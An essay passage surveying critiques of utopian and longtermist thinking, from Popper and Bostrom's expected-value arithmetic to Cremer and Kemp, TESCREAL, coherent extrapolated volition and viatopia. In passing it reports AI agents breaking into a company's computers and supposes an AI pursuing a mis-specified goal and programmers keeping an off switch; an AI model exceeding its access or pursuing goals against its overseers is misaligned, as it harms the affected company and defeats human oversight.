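Members of most of the forgotten newsletters and start-ups lost only time and money. Critics of utopian thinking worry more about projects that gain power. They argue that people who believe a perfect or enormous future is within reach will accept harm to others to reach it, and will believe the harm is justified.

### Popper on blueprints

In *Utopia and Violence*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1948) argued that utopianism leads to violence. He used the term for the view that people can't act rationally in politics until they have settled their ultimate end, which means describing the ideal society and the historical route to it. This view seems to follow from the plausible idea that an action is rational if it makes good use of the available means to reach some end.

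He first argues that science cannot choose between ultimate ends. An engineer can learn from physics how to build a plough or an atomic bomb, but not whether to build one. People who want different ideal societies may therefore argue forever without agreeing, as people of different religions do. But a plan for the whole of society needs a single aim, so the planners have to win over their rivals or crush them. The plan also takes a long time to carry out, and people's ideas change in the meantime. If the planners changed their aim too, they might find that all the earlier sacrifices had served the wrong goal. They therefore have a reason to use propaganda and censorship to keep the aim fixed.

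Popper had written in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, published three years earlier, that rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint "demands a strong centralized rule of a few" (quoted in the essay *The Politics of Democracy*). Rulers with that much power hear few complaints, because complaining is dangerous. If they change everything at once, they also can't tell which change caused which result. They are then likely to make very large mistakes without the ordinary ways of discovering them. Popper's oldest example was Plato's *Republic*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he saw it as a system for stopping all political change, inspired partly by Sparta.

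Popper did not object to ideals or large reforms, and he thought an international court and police force were quite feasible. He advised people to fight evils they could already see, such as disease with hospitals and poverty with a minimum income, because people agree much more easily about what is intolerable than about what is ideal. He also insisted that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations".

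*Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism* (2018), a blog post on the essay, suggests that Popper's argument against utopianism may defeat itself. He hoped to persuade many people by rational argument to give up utopian ends, but if argument can do that, it might also persuade many people to accept the same blueprint. Popper had already granted that argument can help people choose their aims, so he can claim only that they will usually fail to agree. This weaker claim is still plausible, because although a few hundred volunteers can share an ideal, it is hard to think of a whole country that has.

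Popper's alternative, reducing misery, can be as dangerous as a utopian aim if someone pursues it without limits. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. If the ruler's only aim were to remove misery, using the weapon would achieve it completely. Popper did not recommend this, since he wanted people to tackle particular evils and to persuade one another first.

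Marx and Engels refused to draw up plans for a socialist society and mocked the socialists who did, yet governments that claimed to be Marxist killed millions. *The Politics of Democracy* gives Popper's explanation, which is that Marx was a utopian engineer despite himself because he judged every means by one absolute end. Popper also thought Marx discouraged research into practical methods because he expected history to supply them. If Popper is right, rulers can do terrible things with a fixed goal and no blueprint, and their unchecked power may matter more than how detailed their plan is.

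Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 fits Popper's description closely in some ways, since it had a fixed end and left the machine's goals to its engineers. But it harmed nobody, because he couldn't force anyone to take part. Popper's argument that blueprints lead to violence requires a planner who can compel other people. Communes whose members are free to leave don't have that power, and neither do most start-ups. A superintelligence that disabled every army's nuclear weapons, as the plan intended, would have it, and its makers would not have to win an election or a civil war first.

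### Bostrom's sum

Hardly anyone disputes that human extinction would be an evil. But Bostrom's best-known argument for working to prevent it depends mostly on people who don't exist yet, so Popper's advice may not support that argument.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and support a billion people at a time, which allows for 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. He then considered cutting the risk of losing this future by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. In expectation, that reduction is worth a hundred million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸).

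This was his cautious estimate. He thought there could be at least 10⁵² lives if future minds mostly run on computers spread across the reachable universe. He gave that figure a 1 per cent chance of being right and imagined cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. He valued the result at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His figures multiply to 10³⁰, so he understated the answer by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because either number is far larger than the number of people alive.

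Torres, once a longtermist, believes that people could use such sums to justify atrocities. In the 2023 Truthdig article *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres argued that the idea of a future of nearly infinite value becomes dangerous when combined with utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by the total good they produce. Torres asked what could be ruled out if the end is paradise and the end can justify the means.

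Torres borrows an example from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is broadly sympathetic to longtermism. In it, the CIA tells the American president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who took Bostrom's calculation literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. One millionth of 10¹⁶ lives is ten billion, and Germany has about 84 million people, so the attack appears to save more than a hundred times as many lives as it takes.

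Bostrom's sum does not recommend this by itself. The president would also have to believe all of the following:

- Bringing a life into existence in the distant future is worth as much as saving one now.
- Humanity will last for something like a billion years if it survives the present danger.
- The attack lowers the total risk of extinction, even after counting the new dangers it creates.
- No less harmful action would work nearly as well.
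- A tiny chance of a vast benefit should count in full.
- No moral rule forbids killing innocent people to improve the total.

Bostrom presented the equal value of present and future lives as a simplifying assumption. Many philosophers reject it because people who never exist can't lose anything. They can still consider extinction terrible, since everyone alive would die. But on their view about eight billion lives are at stake, and one part in a hundred million of that is 80 lives.

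The assumption that humanity will survive for a billion years is just as questionable. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated, starting with how they treat risk that accumulates over time. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, the average risk per century would have to be about 1 in 540,000 or less. Yet Bostrom described estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century as fairly typical.

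Suppose the risk stays at 10 per cent in every century. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect about ten centuries, counting this one, and about ten billion lives. Lowering this century's risk by one part in a hundred million is then worth about 100 lives instead of 100 million.

Many longtermists reply that the risk will fall sharply once humanity gets through a dangerous period, perhaps because people will settle other planets or because a well-designed superintelligence will protect them. This makes their calculation depend on a kind of utopia. Future people don't need to be especially happy, but their world has to stay safe for millions of centuries, and nobody knows how to build such a world.

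### Whether anything blocks the sum

The attack on Germany is unjustified even by the president's own arithmetic if it raises the risk of extinction by more than the one in a million that the lunatic poses, which it could do by starting a wider nuclear war. Bostrom wrote that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk, good or bad, than through the lives themselves. The same should be true of killing people. Nobody can estimate such effects to within one part in a million, so an honest calculation gives no clear answer. This is a weak safeguard in practice, because the politicians Häggström worried about may calculate badly or fail to recognize the uncertainty.

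People could also refuse to act on very small probabilities. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a critique of existential-risk research by two scholars who have worked in the field, retells the story of Pascal's mugging. A stranger who claims to be a wizard offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. However little Pascal believes him, the promised reward is large enough to outweigh the doubt. Pascal would keep his wallet if he treated every chance below one in a million as zero. But if a thousand people each lower the risk of extinction by one part in a hundred million, together they lower it by one in a hundred thousand, and under this rule each of them would have to count the effort as worthless. The rule also doesn't restrain someone who thinks the danger is large, as Yudkowsky does.

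The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "side constraint" for a limit on what people may do in pursuit of any goal. If killing innocent people is always wrong, no benefit can justify it, however large. Many people hold a milder rule, that killing is wrong unless it prevents a great enough disaster, and a large enough benefit might justify killing under that rule. The milder rule forbids the German attack only if removing a one-in-a-million chance of disaster doesn't count as preventing a disaster. Neither rule does much about neglect. A donor who pays for AI research instead of malaria nets kills nobody, but some people the nets would have saved may die.

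The difference between killing and neglect also matters to a dispute about what Bostrom meant. He proposed a principle called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He described it as a "rule of thumb" and added that there are clearly other moral ends. *Whose Survival?* (Højme, 2019) calls this caveat a "ruse", because Bostrom then warns against wasting altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Højme is right that the passage gives people now alive a low priority. But the passage is about how to allocate limited altruism, and nothing in it permits violence. Some critics think reasoning of this type led Bankman-Fried to commit fraud at FTX, although he also had the usual motives for fraud.

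### Yudkowsky's treaty and Torres's history

Torres's main present-day example is Yudkowsky's proposal to enforce a ban on advanced AI by bombing data centres. In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky accepted some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. When someone asked him online how many people could die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive "to form a viable reproductive population", because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday." Torres concluded that Yudkowsky would let more than eight billion people die for a techno-utopia. As Truthdig also records, Yudkowsky denies ever having called for individual terrorism, and he proposed conventional strikes by states, not nuclear ones.

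Rough arithmetic shows how much the distant future matters to this proposal. In *Treacherous Utopia*, a FARSIGHT magazine article about longtermism, Torres estimated that a nuclear war would kill perhaps five billion of the world's eight billion people. Suppose that enforcing the ban made such a war certain but removed all danger from AI. If only people now alive count, the ban saves lives if AI has more than a 62.5 per cent chance of killing everyone. If 10¹⁶ future lives count too, and the survivors of the war can rebuild, the ban is worthwhile if that chance is above about one in two million. If the war were only possible, both thresholds would fall in proportion to its probability. Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger is so high that his case doesn't need future people. Someone who put the danger at 5 per cent and accepted the same war would be relying almost entirely on future lives.

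Torres also quotes leaked minutes from an AI safety workshop in Berkeley in late 2022. One entry reads "Solution: be Ted Kaczynski", a reference to the American who mailed bombs to scientists and others. Torres admits that nobody can tell from the minutes how serious the participants were, and a later suggestion about mailing bombs to AI companies ends in "lol".

In FARSIGHT, Torres cited Hitler, who promised a thousand-year Reich and started the bloodiest war ever fought, and the Taiping movement, which tried to set up a Heavenly Kingdom in nineteenth-century China. More than 30 million people died in the Taiping conflict, by Torres's figure. But Torres's warning is about utopianism combined with utilitarian arithmetic, and neither movement combined the two. The Nazis held that some people's lives had no value, whereas Bostrom counts every life equally. The Taiping were utopian, and their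 leader, who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, wanted to abolish private ownership of land. But his followers thought they were obeying God, and many of the victims starved or were killed by the imperial armies. Stalin's collectivisation of farming is a closer match, because Soviet leaders openly demanded sacrifices for a better future, and several million people starved.

Even a close historical parallel would be weak evidence if Torres chose it because it ended in slaughter. Many American communes of the nineteenth century had utopian aims, and most of them broke up without killing anyone. The First World War killed millions of people and was not fought for a utopia. The utopians who committed mass murder had an army or a police force and faced no opposition strong enough to stop them, and neither was true of the communes.

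Anders Sandberg, who admits that he probably belongs to all the movements that Torres criticises, told FARSIGHT that he had never met a longtermist who condoned violence. He said that longtermists constantly debate the paradoxes of near-infinite value, while hardly anyone outside their community seems to care. He added that religion has led to wars and the search for justice has led to the Gulag, so critics should judge what people believe and do, not the most extreme version of their ideas. This is a fair test, but it can't yet settle much because longtermists have had influence over governments for only a few years.

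### When standing still counts as a catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp share some of Torres's fears, but they mainly criticize how researchers define and measure risk. They call the dominant method the techno-utopian approach and say it combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being, if necessary by creating more happy people.

Their argument starts from Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any future in which humanity permanently fails to reach "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. On this definition, a billion years of peaceful, equal and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe. Two existential catastrophes needn't be equally bad, but for a total utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's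 figures, this peaceful world is practically as bad as extinction, because it contains only 10¹⁶ of a possible 10⁵² lives, a 10⁻³⁶ share.

Cremer and Kemp then observe that most of the danger comes from the technologies that maturity requires. They cite a best guess of 0 to 0.05 per cent per century for the risk of extinction from natural causes, while several researchers put total existential risk this century at one in six or more. The simplest remedy would be to stop developing the most dangerous technologies, but if stopping for good is itself a catastrophe, researchers have to look for others. Some suggest developing protective technologies first and dangerous ones later, though Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell years in advance which are which.

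Another remedy is much closer surveillance. Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that some future invention could by default destroy civilisation. One protection he described was a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, worn by every citizen and monitored by "freedom officers" who could send drones or the police. Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the harm that such measures might do. They note that the United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the threat of nuclear war led it to give the president sole power to launch its missiles. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the disaster.

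Bostrom's defenders can reply that he was exploring what a particular kind of invention would require, and didn't claim that anyone had found one. They can also point to the word "permanently" in his definition, which allows for a very long pause. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which Gleiberman discusses at length, Bostrom calculated that colonising space one second sooner could add more than 10²⁹ human lives, but he concluded that safety mattered far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so one extra percentage point in the chance of reaching them is worth more than 10 million years of delay. By that reasoning, even a ban lasting centuries would be worthwhile if it made AI slightly safer.

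MIRI has drawn much the same conclusion. Its leaders hold most of the values that Cremer and Kemp criticise, yet they campaign for the kind of ban that Cremer and Kemp accuse the field of ignoring. (An earlier version of the critique appeared in 2021, before that campaign began.) Holding these values therefore doesn't by itself lead to a reckless policy. The values are more dangerous when people also believe that nobody can stop a technology, a belief that helped to justify the AI race.

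Cremer and Kemp dispute that belief too. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt its enemy's supply routes. A 1976 convention then banned the hostile use of such methods and, in Cremer and Kemp's view, seems to have curtailed further research. This is encouraging, but weather modification was fairly easy to give up because it never worked very well. AI would probably be harder to give up, since it works and earns a great deal of money.

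### Letting citizens decide

Cremer and Kemp propose separating the science of risk from arguments about the ideal future. They argue that researchers can study what might kill everyone without agreeing on what humanity should become. Researchers should examine how disasters interact with one another and with a society's weaknesses, rather than look for a single hazard that could kill everyone. They should also state any moral assumptions their work depends on and submit their policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would have to live with the results.

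Such assemblies would serve partly as a safeguard. Cremer and Kemp think it very unlikely that a varied group of citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the odds of an "intergalactic techno-utopia". They also expect varied groups to make better judgements, relying on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers beats a group of the best individuals. The best individuals often think alike and get stuck in the same place, while a diverse group is more likely to include someone who can see a way forward. But the model assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a better answer. That is reasonable when estimating how likely a volcano is to erupt, but not when deciding whether people should become posthuman, because they disagree about the ends, as Popper warned.

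Future people can't attend an assembly either. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, an essay defending transhumanism, raises this problem against writers who want to keep humanity roughly as it is. Living voters might also protect themselves from one danger by increasing another, for example by rejecting nuclear power and burning more coal. No global assembly exists, and a national one would not represent the foreigners its technology endangers; the only state that has used nuclear weapons in war was a democracy.

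Cremer and Kemp accept that a moral view can be unpopular but right. They argue that a small, wealthy and fairly uniform group should not gamble with everyone's future when nobody knows which view is right. This argument is persuasive, and it would apply equally to a small group of pessimists who wanted to shut down every laboratory.

### The TESCREAL bundle and its ancestors

Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led an AI ethics team at Google, make a broader charge. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope that our descendants will spread through the universe and remake it), Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. They treat the seven as one bundle because the same people and hopes recur across them. In a 2024 paper they argued that the bundle descends from eugenics, the movement to improve the human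 population by controlling who has children, and that it is driving the race to build AGI.

The genealogy has a factual basis. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) summarises the thesis that the bundle relies on early eugenicists' ideas about IQ and that most of its supporters dream of a machine more intelligent and rational than any human. These ideas are supposed to lead to harm in two ways. People who rank minds by intelligence may care less about those they rank low, and people who worry about humanity as a whole may overlook injuries to one group, such as Black people, because those injuries don't threaten the species.

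Silva and Oduro looked for evidence of this neglect in research. They used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,182 about AI safety. Only 8 of these mentioned race, and none named Black communities. About 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the AI ethics papers.

Part of this striking gap comes from the method. Silva and Oduro assigned each paper to one main category and listed discrimination under ethics, so a paper about racist software would usually count as ethics. Race was also a rare subject overall, and only 254 of the 69,290 papers focused on it. The figures show that the fastest-growing kind of research on AI's dangers pays almost no attention to racism, but they can't show that eugenics is the reason.

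*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports the main replies. Some researchers object that the acronym conflates distinct ideas. They add that preventing an AI catastrophe would be worthwhile whatever else the advocates of prevention believe.

The members of the bundle disagree with one another. Goertzel wants AGI sooner, and Yudkowsky wants governments to forbid it. The Extropians distrusted the state, but in 2002 James Hughes, a leading figure in the World Transhumanist Association, advised transhumanists to "embrace the need for government action" to make new technologies safe and available to everyone. Gleiberman regards this advice as a rebranding of the same goals for a wider public. That may be partly right, but a movement that asks for regulation and equal access has also changed its politics.

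Gebru and Torres can answer that people who want the same future may quarrel bitterly about how to reach it. Even MIRI's leaders hope that a more intelligent humanity will eventually build superintelligence safely. The acronym is therefore useful for tracing shared hopes, friendships and money, but it is a poor guide to what anyone will do, because the same hopes have led some people to found AI companies and others to demand that governments stop them. Critics count Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as part of the bundle, yet the institute's March 2023 letter asked for a pause, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow and colleagues recount that other researchers complained that the letter put speculative dangers ahead of harms that AI was already causing. They may have been right about its priorities, but the letter did ask every company to slow down.

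A belief with shameful origins can still be true. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", also invented the statistical measure of correlation, and researchers now use methods based on his to detect racial discrimination. Shameful origins are a good reason to check a belief for inherited assumptions, such as the idea that one number can rank minds, but they don't show that it has any.

Forced sterilisation by a government, which many American states once practised, is also importantly different from a treatment that a person chooses. Transhumanists generally defend only the second. But free choices can cause harm too. Cremer and Kemp warn that human enhancement could produce a biological caste system, with an enhanced elite ruling everyone else.

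### Becker's doubts about the future itself

In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as a physicist, argues that the utopian visions are implausible. He considers superintelligence a fantasy and doesn't expect people to settle in space. Even if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were coming, he would stay on Earth rather than move to a base on Mars, because everyone on Earth would probably die, but everyone on Mars would "definitely die" without supplies from Earth. He argues that most of humanity's greatest problems are social and that better technology is unlikely to solve them. If he is right, people who make sacrifices for these futures will get nothing in return.

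In a scathing review, Ćirković, an astronomer who once edited a book with Bostrom, accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence impossible while asking governments to stop companies from building it. But Becker may reasonably fear the attempt without believing it can succeed, because a company can waste enormous sums and gain dangerous power while pursuing something impossible. Ćirković argues more convincingly that a Mars colony's early dependence on supplies doesn't prove it would always need them. However, he calls later independence "almost certain", which is rash given how badly such forecasts have done.

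Becker's argument about Mars is stronger than his argument about AI. An AI system that breaks into a company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, is dangerous whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

Becker's doubts also barely affect Bostrom's calculation. The cautious figure of 10¹⁶ lives doesn't depend on spaceships or digital minds. To reduce the expected value of the larger figure, 10⁵², to the same level, Becker would have to show that the chance of such a future is below 10⁻³⁶, and no argument about engineering is that reliable. Anyone who accepts the arithmetic can therefore agree that Becker is almost certainly right and still reach the same conclusion. To persuade them, he would have to show that multiplying huge values by tiny probabilities is a bad way to make decisions.

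### Taking the utopia away

We can test how far each argument is about utopian thinking by removing the utopia and seeing what remains. Little of Popper's argument would remain, because rulers can be tyrants for many reasons, but without an ideal society to build they have no special need to stamp out rival ideals. His argument therefore comes closest to being about utopian thinking as such, though it covers only blueprints that somebody has the power to impose.

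Bostrom's calculation could be used to justify harm even without a utopia. If future people are no happier or healthier than people are now, there could still be 10¹⁶ of them, and the president could still persuade himself to destroy Germany. Torres mainly objects to adding up lives across time and setting no limit on what people may do to increase the total. A utopia makes that total larger and can make a long, safe future easier to believe in.

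Only part of Cremer and Kemp's argument depends on utopian aims. Only someone with a high-technology future in mind would count a permanent halt to technological progress as a catastrophe. But governments have also abused emergency powers to fight terrorists and foreign armies, without any utopian goal. The TESCREAL thesis is largely about who controls a technology and whose injuries they notice, and the same questions would apply to AI companies that promised only profits.

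Becker objects to bad forecasting. If engineers were twenty years from building a self-sufficient city on Mars, he would have to withdraw much of his book, but Cremer and Kemp would have more reason to worry.

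## Aiming at a good future without a blueprint

Max More took much of his philosophy from Popper and shared his distrust of blueprints. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) called for an "open society" and "piecemeal" reform, two terms that Popper had made famous. In place of utopia he proposed "extropia", a set of goals that recede as people approach them. In the Humanity+ essay he complained that critics confuse continual improvement with a longing for final perfection. He expected life to still have dangers and conflicts even if transhumanists succeeded.

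Seeking perpetual progress answers the charge of wanting a perfect society, but gives little guidance about direction. Two people who both want perpetual progress may disagree about whether replacing the brain with a computer would be progress. Max More would let each of them choose. He even accepted strict, hierarchical communities within an open society, "so long as individuals are free to leave".

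Robert Nozick had worked out a similar idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any one society could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha. He imagined that anyone could create a world with any inhabitants they liked, but that the inhabitants could leave and create worlds of their own, so a tyrant's world would soon be empty. Nozick thought the nearest real equivalent was a minimal state in which people may found communities on any principles, including communist or religious ones, and move between them. He called this a framework for utopias. Friedman's floating cities were an attempt to build something like it.

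The right to leave is less useful to people who can't afford to leave, as some members of Leverage discovered. Nozick also saw a difficulty with children, who may never learn that other ways of life exist. A larger problem is that some mistakes harm people outside the community that makes them. If one community releases an engineered virus or builds a superintelligence it can't control, people in all the others may die. A government that could reliably prevent this would have to watch laboratories everywhere, so it would no longer be minimal.

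### Asking what humanity would want

Anyone who builds a superintelligence has to give it an aim. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to choose one without deciding what a good future contains. He wanted the machine to work out what humanity would want under better conditions and to act on that.

Yudkowsky began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky said Fred's volition was to get box B, and he used "extrapolating" to mean predicting what a person would choose if they were better placed to choose.

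The AI would extrapolate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". To explain the third condition, Yudkowsky supposed that Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred, and he sincerely wishes he were someone who didn't hate. The AI would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition. The fourth condition is there because people change one another's minds, so predicting what each would decide alone would be misleading.

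The AI would do this for everyone alive, giving the programmers' wishes no more weight than anyone else's. Yudkowsky defended this by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly feared making a mistake. Neither side would want the other to write its own morality into the AI, so each would advise the other to include everyone in the world.

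People's extrapolated wishes would still conflict, and the AI would act only where they largely agreed. Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where people's future choices were unpredictable, it would leave their options open, and if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would shut down safely. Yudkowsky expected more agreement than we see today, partly because many quarrels rest on mistakes of fact. He also thought hatreds tend to cancel out because enemies want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

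He meant this procedure to be temporary. Its first task would be to work out what humanity wanted in its place, which might be a different program, a constitution or nothing at all. For this reason he rejected the simpler plan of giving each person their own wish. A collective decision could later give power to individuals, but if the programmers started with individuals, they would have to fix the rules between them permanently and get them right the first time. Within two days of writing the essay, he also had doubts about his rules for handling conflict, because a requirement to compromise might make the original design too hard to replace.

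Yudkowsky admitted that the procedure could go badly wrong. If 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refused to prevent this with a bill of rights because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Instead, he considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted result and could only approve or stop it.

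A later criticism concerns a version in which groups bargain over the result. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on the proposal, mentions Bostrom's idea of a parliament of moral views as a way to give minorities some influence. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that the outcome depends on what happens if the bargaining fails. Suppose one person, chosen by lot, then becomes dictator of everything, and 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. If that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to everyone else, which is slightly worse than an empty universe. They would give the 1 per cent almost anything to avoid it. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart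 enough to carry out the proposal.

The more basic limit is that the programmers would first need a superintelligence that reliably pursued the aim they gave it. Yudkowsky regarded this as a harder problem than defining volition. In 2004 he wrote that the definition needn't be exactly right at the first attempt, because the AI could improve it and the programmers would keep an off switch until a final decision to let it run. But an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces, and it would have no reason to consider anyone's volition.

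Arbital therefore considers it unlikely that anyone could get all this right with the first smarter-than-human AI, and reserves the proposal for a second one. The first would carry out some limited task that removed the immediate danger. This lowers the demands on the first AI, but its makers would still have to control something extremely powerful and then refrain from using it for their own benefit.

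### Taking time to decide

Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed a "long reflection," in which people would work out for themselves what future to aim for. It would come after humanity has made itself safe from catastrophe and before it does anything irreversible, such as settling the galaxy. MacAskill, who works at the research group Forethought, describes it in the group's *Viatopia* (2026) as a stable period in which people debate the nature of the good life and determine what the most flourishing society would be.

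A debate among living people has an advantage over an AI's forecast of one, because the participants can follow the arguments, object to them, and reopen a conclusion when they notice it has gone wrong. But somebody would have to stop impatient groups from acting in the meantime, since a single group that sent self-copying machines to other stars could settle the question for everyone. Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that only a very powerful world government could enforce such a wait, and that it might never give up its power. The participants might also fail to agree, and the people in charge would then have to wait longer or impose an answer.

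Another objection to the long reflection is that if it held back medicine as well as space travel, everyone who began it would die before it ended. More objects to forgoing AI for the same reason. Supporters of the long reflection could reply that most medical research is reversible enough to continue. They would then need a way to decide which technologies could go ahead, and that decision already depends on some view of what a good future requires.

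### Why described utopias put people off

Yudkowsky, Ord and MacAskill all avoided describing daily life in the future they hoped for. Holden Karnofsky gave a reason for avoiding it in a 2021 blog post. He observed that utopias tend to sound dull, because nobody in them has a serious problem, and uniform, because everyone seems to pick from the same list of pleasant activities. They also sound alien, because a writer who tries to please every reader has to leave out the particular friends, places and struggles that people love. Karnofsky still thought a much better world was possible, even though any short description of it put readers off.

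Yudkowsky made a related point in 2004 by imagining Americans from 1800 seeing the country in 2000. Many would have been horrified by interracial marriage, including most of those who opposed slavery. He concluded that something about the distant future is certain to horrify us, however good that future is. This is a fair warning against trusting disgust, but horror at a bad future would feel much the same as the mistaken horror of the people of 1800. The argument is also dangerous to give to rulers, because they could use it to dismiss every complaint about a plan.

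Bostrom addressed the problem of description directly in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumed that AI had turned out to be safe, that people governed it decently and that technology could do nearly everything, and asked what would be left for anyone to do. Losing paid work is the easier part, since retired people often live well, raising grandchildren, keeping fit and learning languages. Bostrom then supposed that a drug could keep people fit, a device could put a language straight into the brain, and a robot could look after children better than their parents. People would then not need to make an effort even in their free time.

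Bostrom answers that people could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that rule out help, as mountaineers do when they refuse a helicopter. Other purposes would come from relationships and traditions in which it matters who does something. For example, someone who wants an old friend at her wedding wouldn't accept a more entertaining robot instead. These answers are sensible, and they make Bostrom's future more attractive than most utopias. But he doesn't explain how to reach it, and he assumes that the problems the other proposals are meant to address, including who governs the machines, have been solved. The book is useful mainly for judging whether such a future would be worth the effort of reaching it.

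### A narrow target and a place to stop on the way

Since 2025 MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have argued that even a safe and wealthy future could fall far short of the best one. In *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025), they use "eutopia" for a truly good future and think that reaching one means hitting a narrow target. A society might end poverty and disease but mistreat the digital minds that do its work, waste nearly all the resources of space, or be wrong about what makes a life good.

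The size of the target depends on how such mistakes combine. Suppose that ten things matter and that a society gets each of them 90 per cent right. If the value of its future is the average of the ten, it achieves 90 per cent of what was possible. If the ten multiply, it achieves 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and a complete failure on any one reduces the value to nothing. Multiplication is plausible in some cases, since size doesn't make a huge civilisation of miserable people good. It is less plausible in others, since a world with no music would be poorer but few people would call it worthless.

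In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill separates the chance that humanity survives from how well things go if it does. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and would then achieve 10 per cent of the best possible value. The expected value is 8 per cent of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, while making the future as good as possible, without changing the risk, would raise it to 80 per cent. The second gain is 36 times the first. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) therefore reject Bostrom's maxipok principle as a guide to the long-term future. They argue that people can also influence that future by shaping which values, institutions and distribution of power become fixed.

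The calculation compares two complete solutions and leaves out how hard it is to make progress on either. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view. People broadly know what preventing a pandemic involves, but not how to improve the values of a civilisation thousands of years from now.

Believing that nearly all futures are poor could also bring back blueprint thinking, because it gives people a reason to steer hard towards the future they prefer. MacAskill draws the opposite conclusion, because earlier generations were confident about perfect societies that now look terrible, and he expects our own designs to look as bad to our descendants. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society could find its way to a very good future, even without yet knowing what that future is. He compares this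 to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a route.

MacAskill's provisional list of what viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, an ability to avoid war and very low levels of catastrophic risk. It also includes keeping many futures possible and arranging debates so that better arguments win. More's extropia and Nozick's framework have some of these features. MacAskill thinks that solving urgent problems one at a time, as Popper advised, won't be enough during the arrival of superintelligence, because it doesn't help people decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

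The list doesn't settle that question either. Abundance and scientific knowledge favour speed, while low risk favours delay, and MacAskill hasn't yet said how much of one to give up for the other. He wants viatopia's institutions to be hard to overturn, which would protect them from a dictator but also make any mistakes in them harder to correct. He doesn't say in the essay who should set up these institutions or build superintelligence.

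| Proposal | Who decides? | Can people undo errors? | What must exist first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropia and Nozick's framework | Each person, by joining or leaving | Usually, unless one community's error kills people elsewhere | A state that protects the right to leave |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | An AI, by predicting everyone's wishes | Easily until the programmers give up the off switch | A superintelligence that reliably follows its aim |
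| Long reflection | Humanity, through institutions nobody has designed | Yes in the debate, less easily in whatever enforces the wait | Lasting safety from catastrophe |
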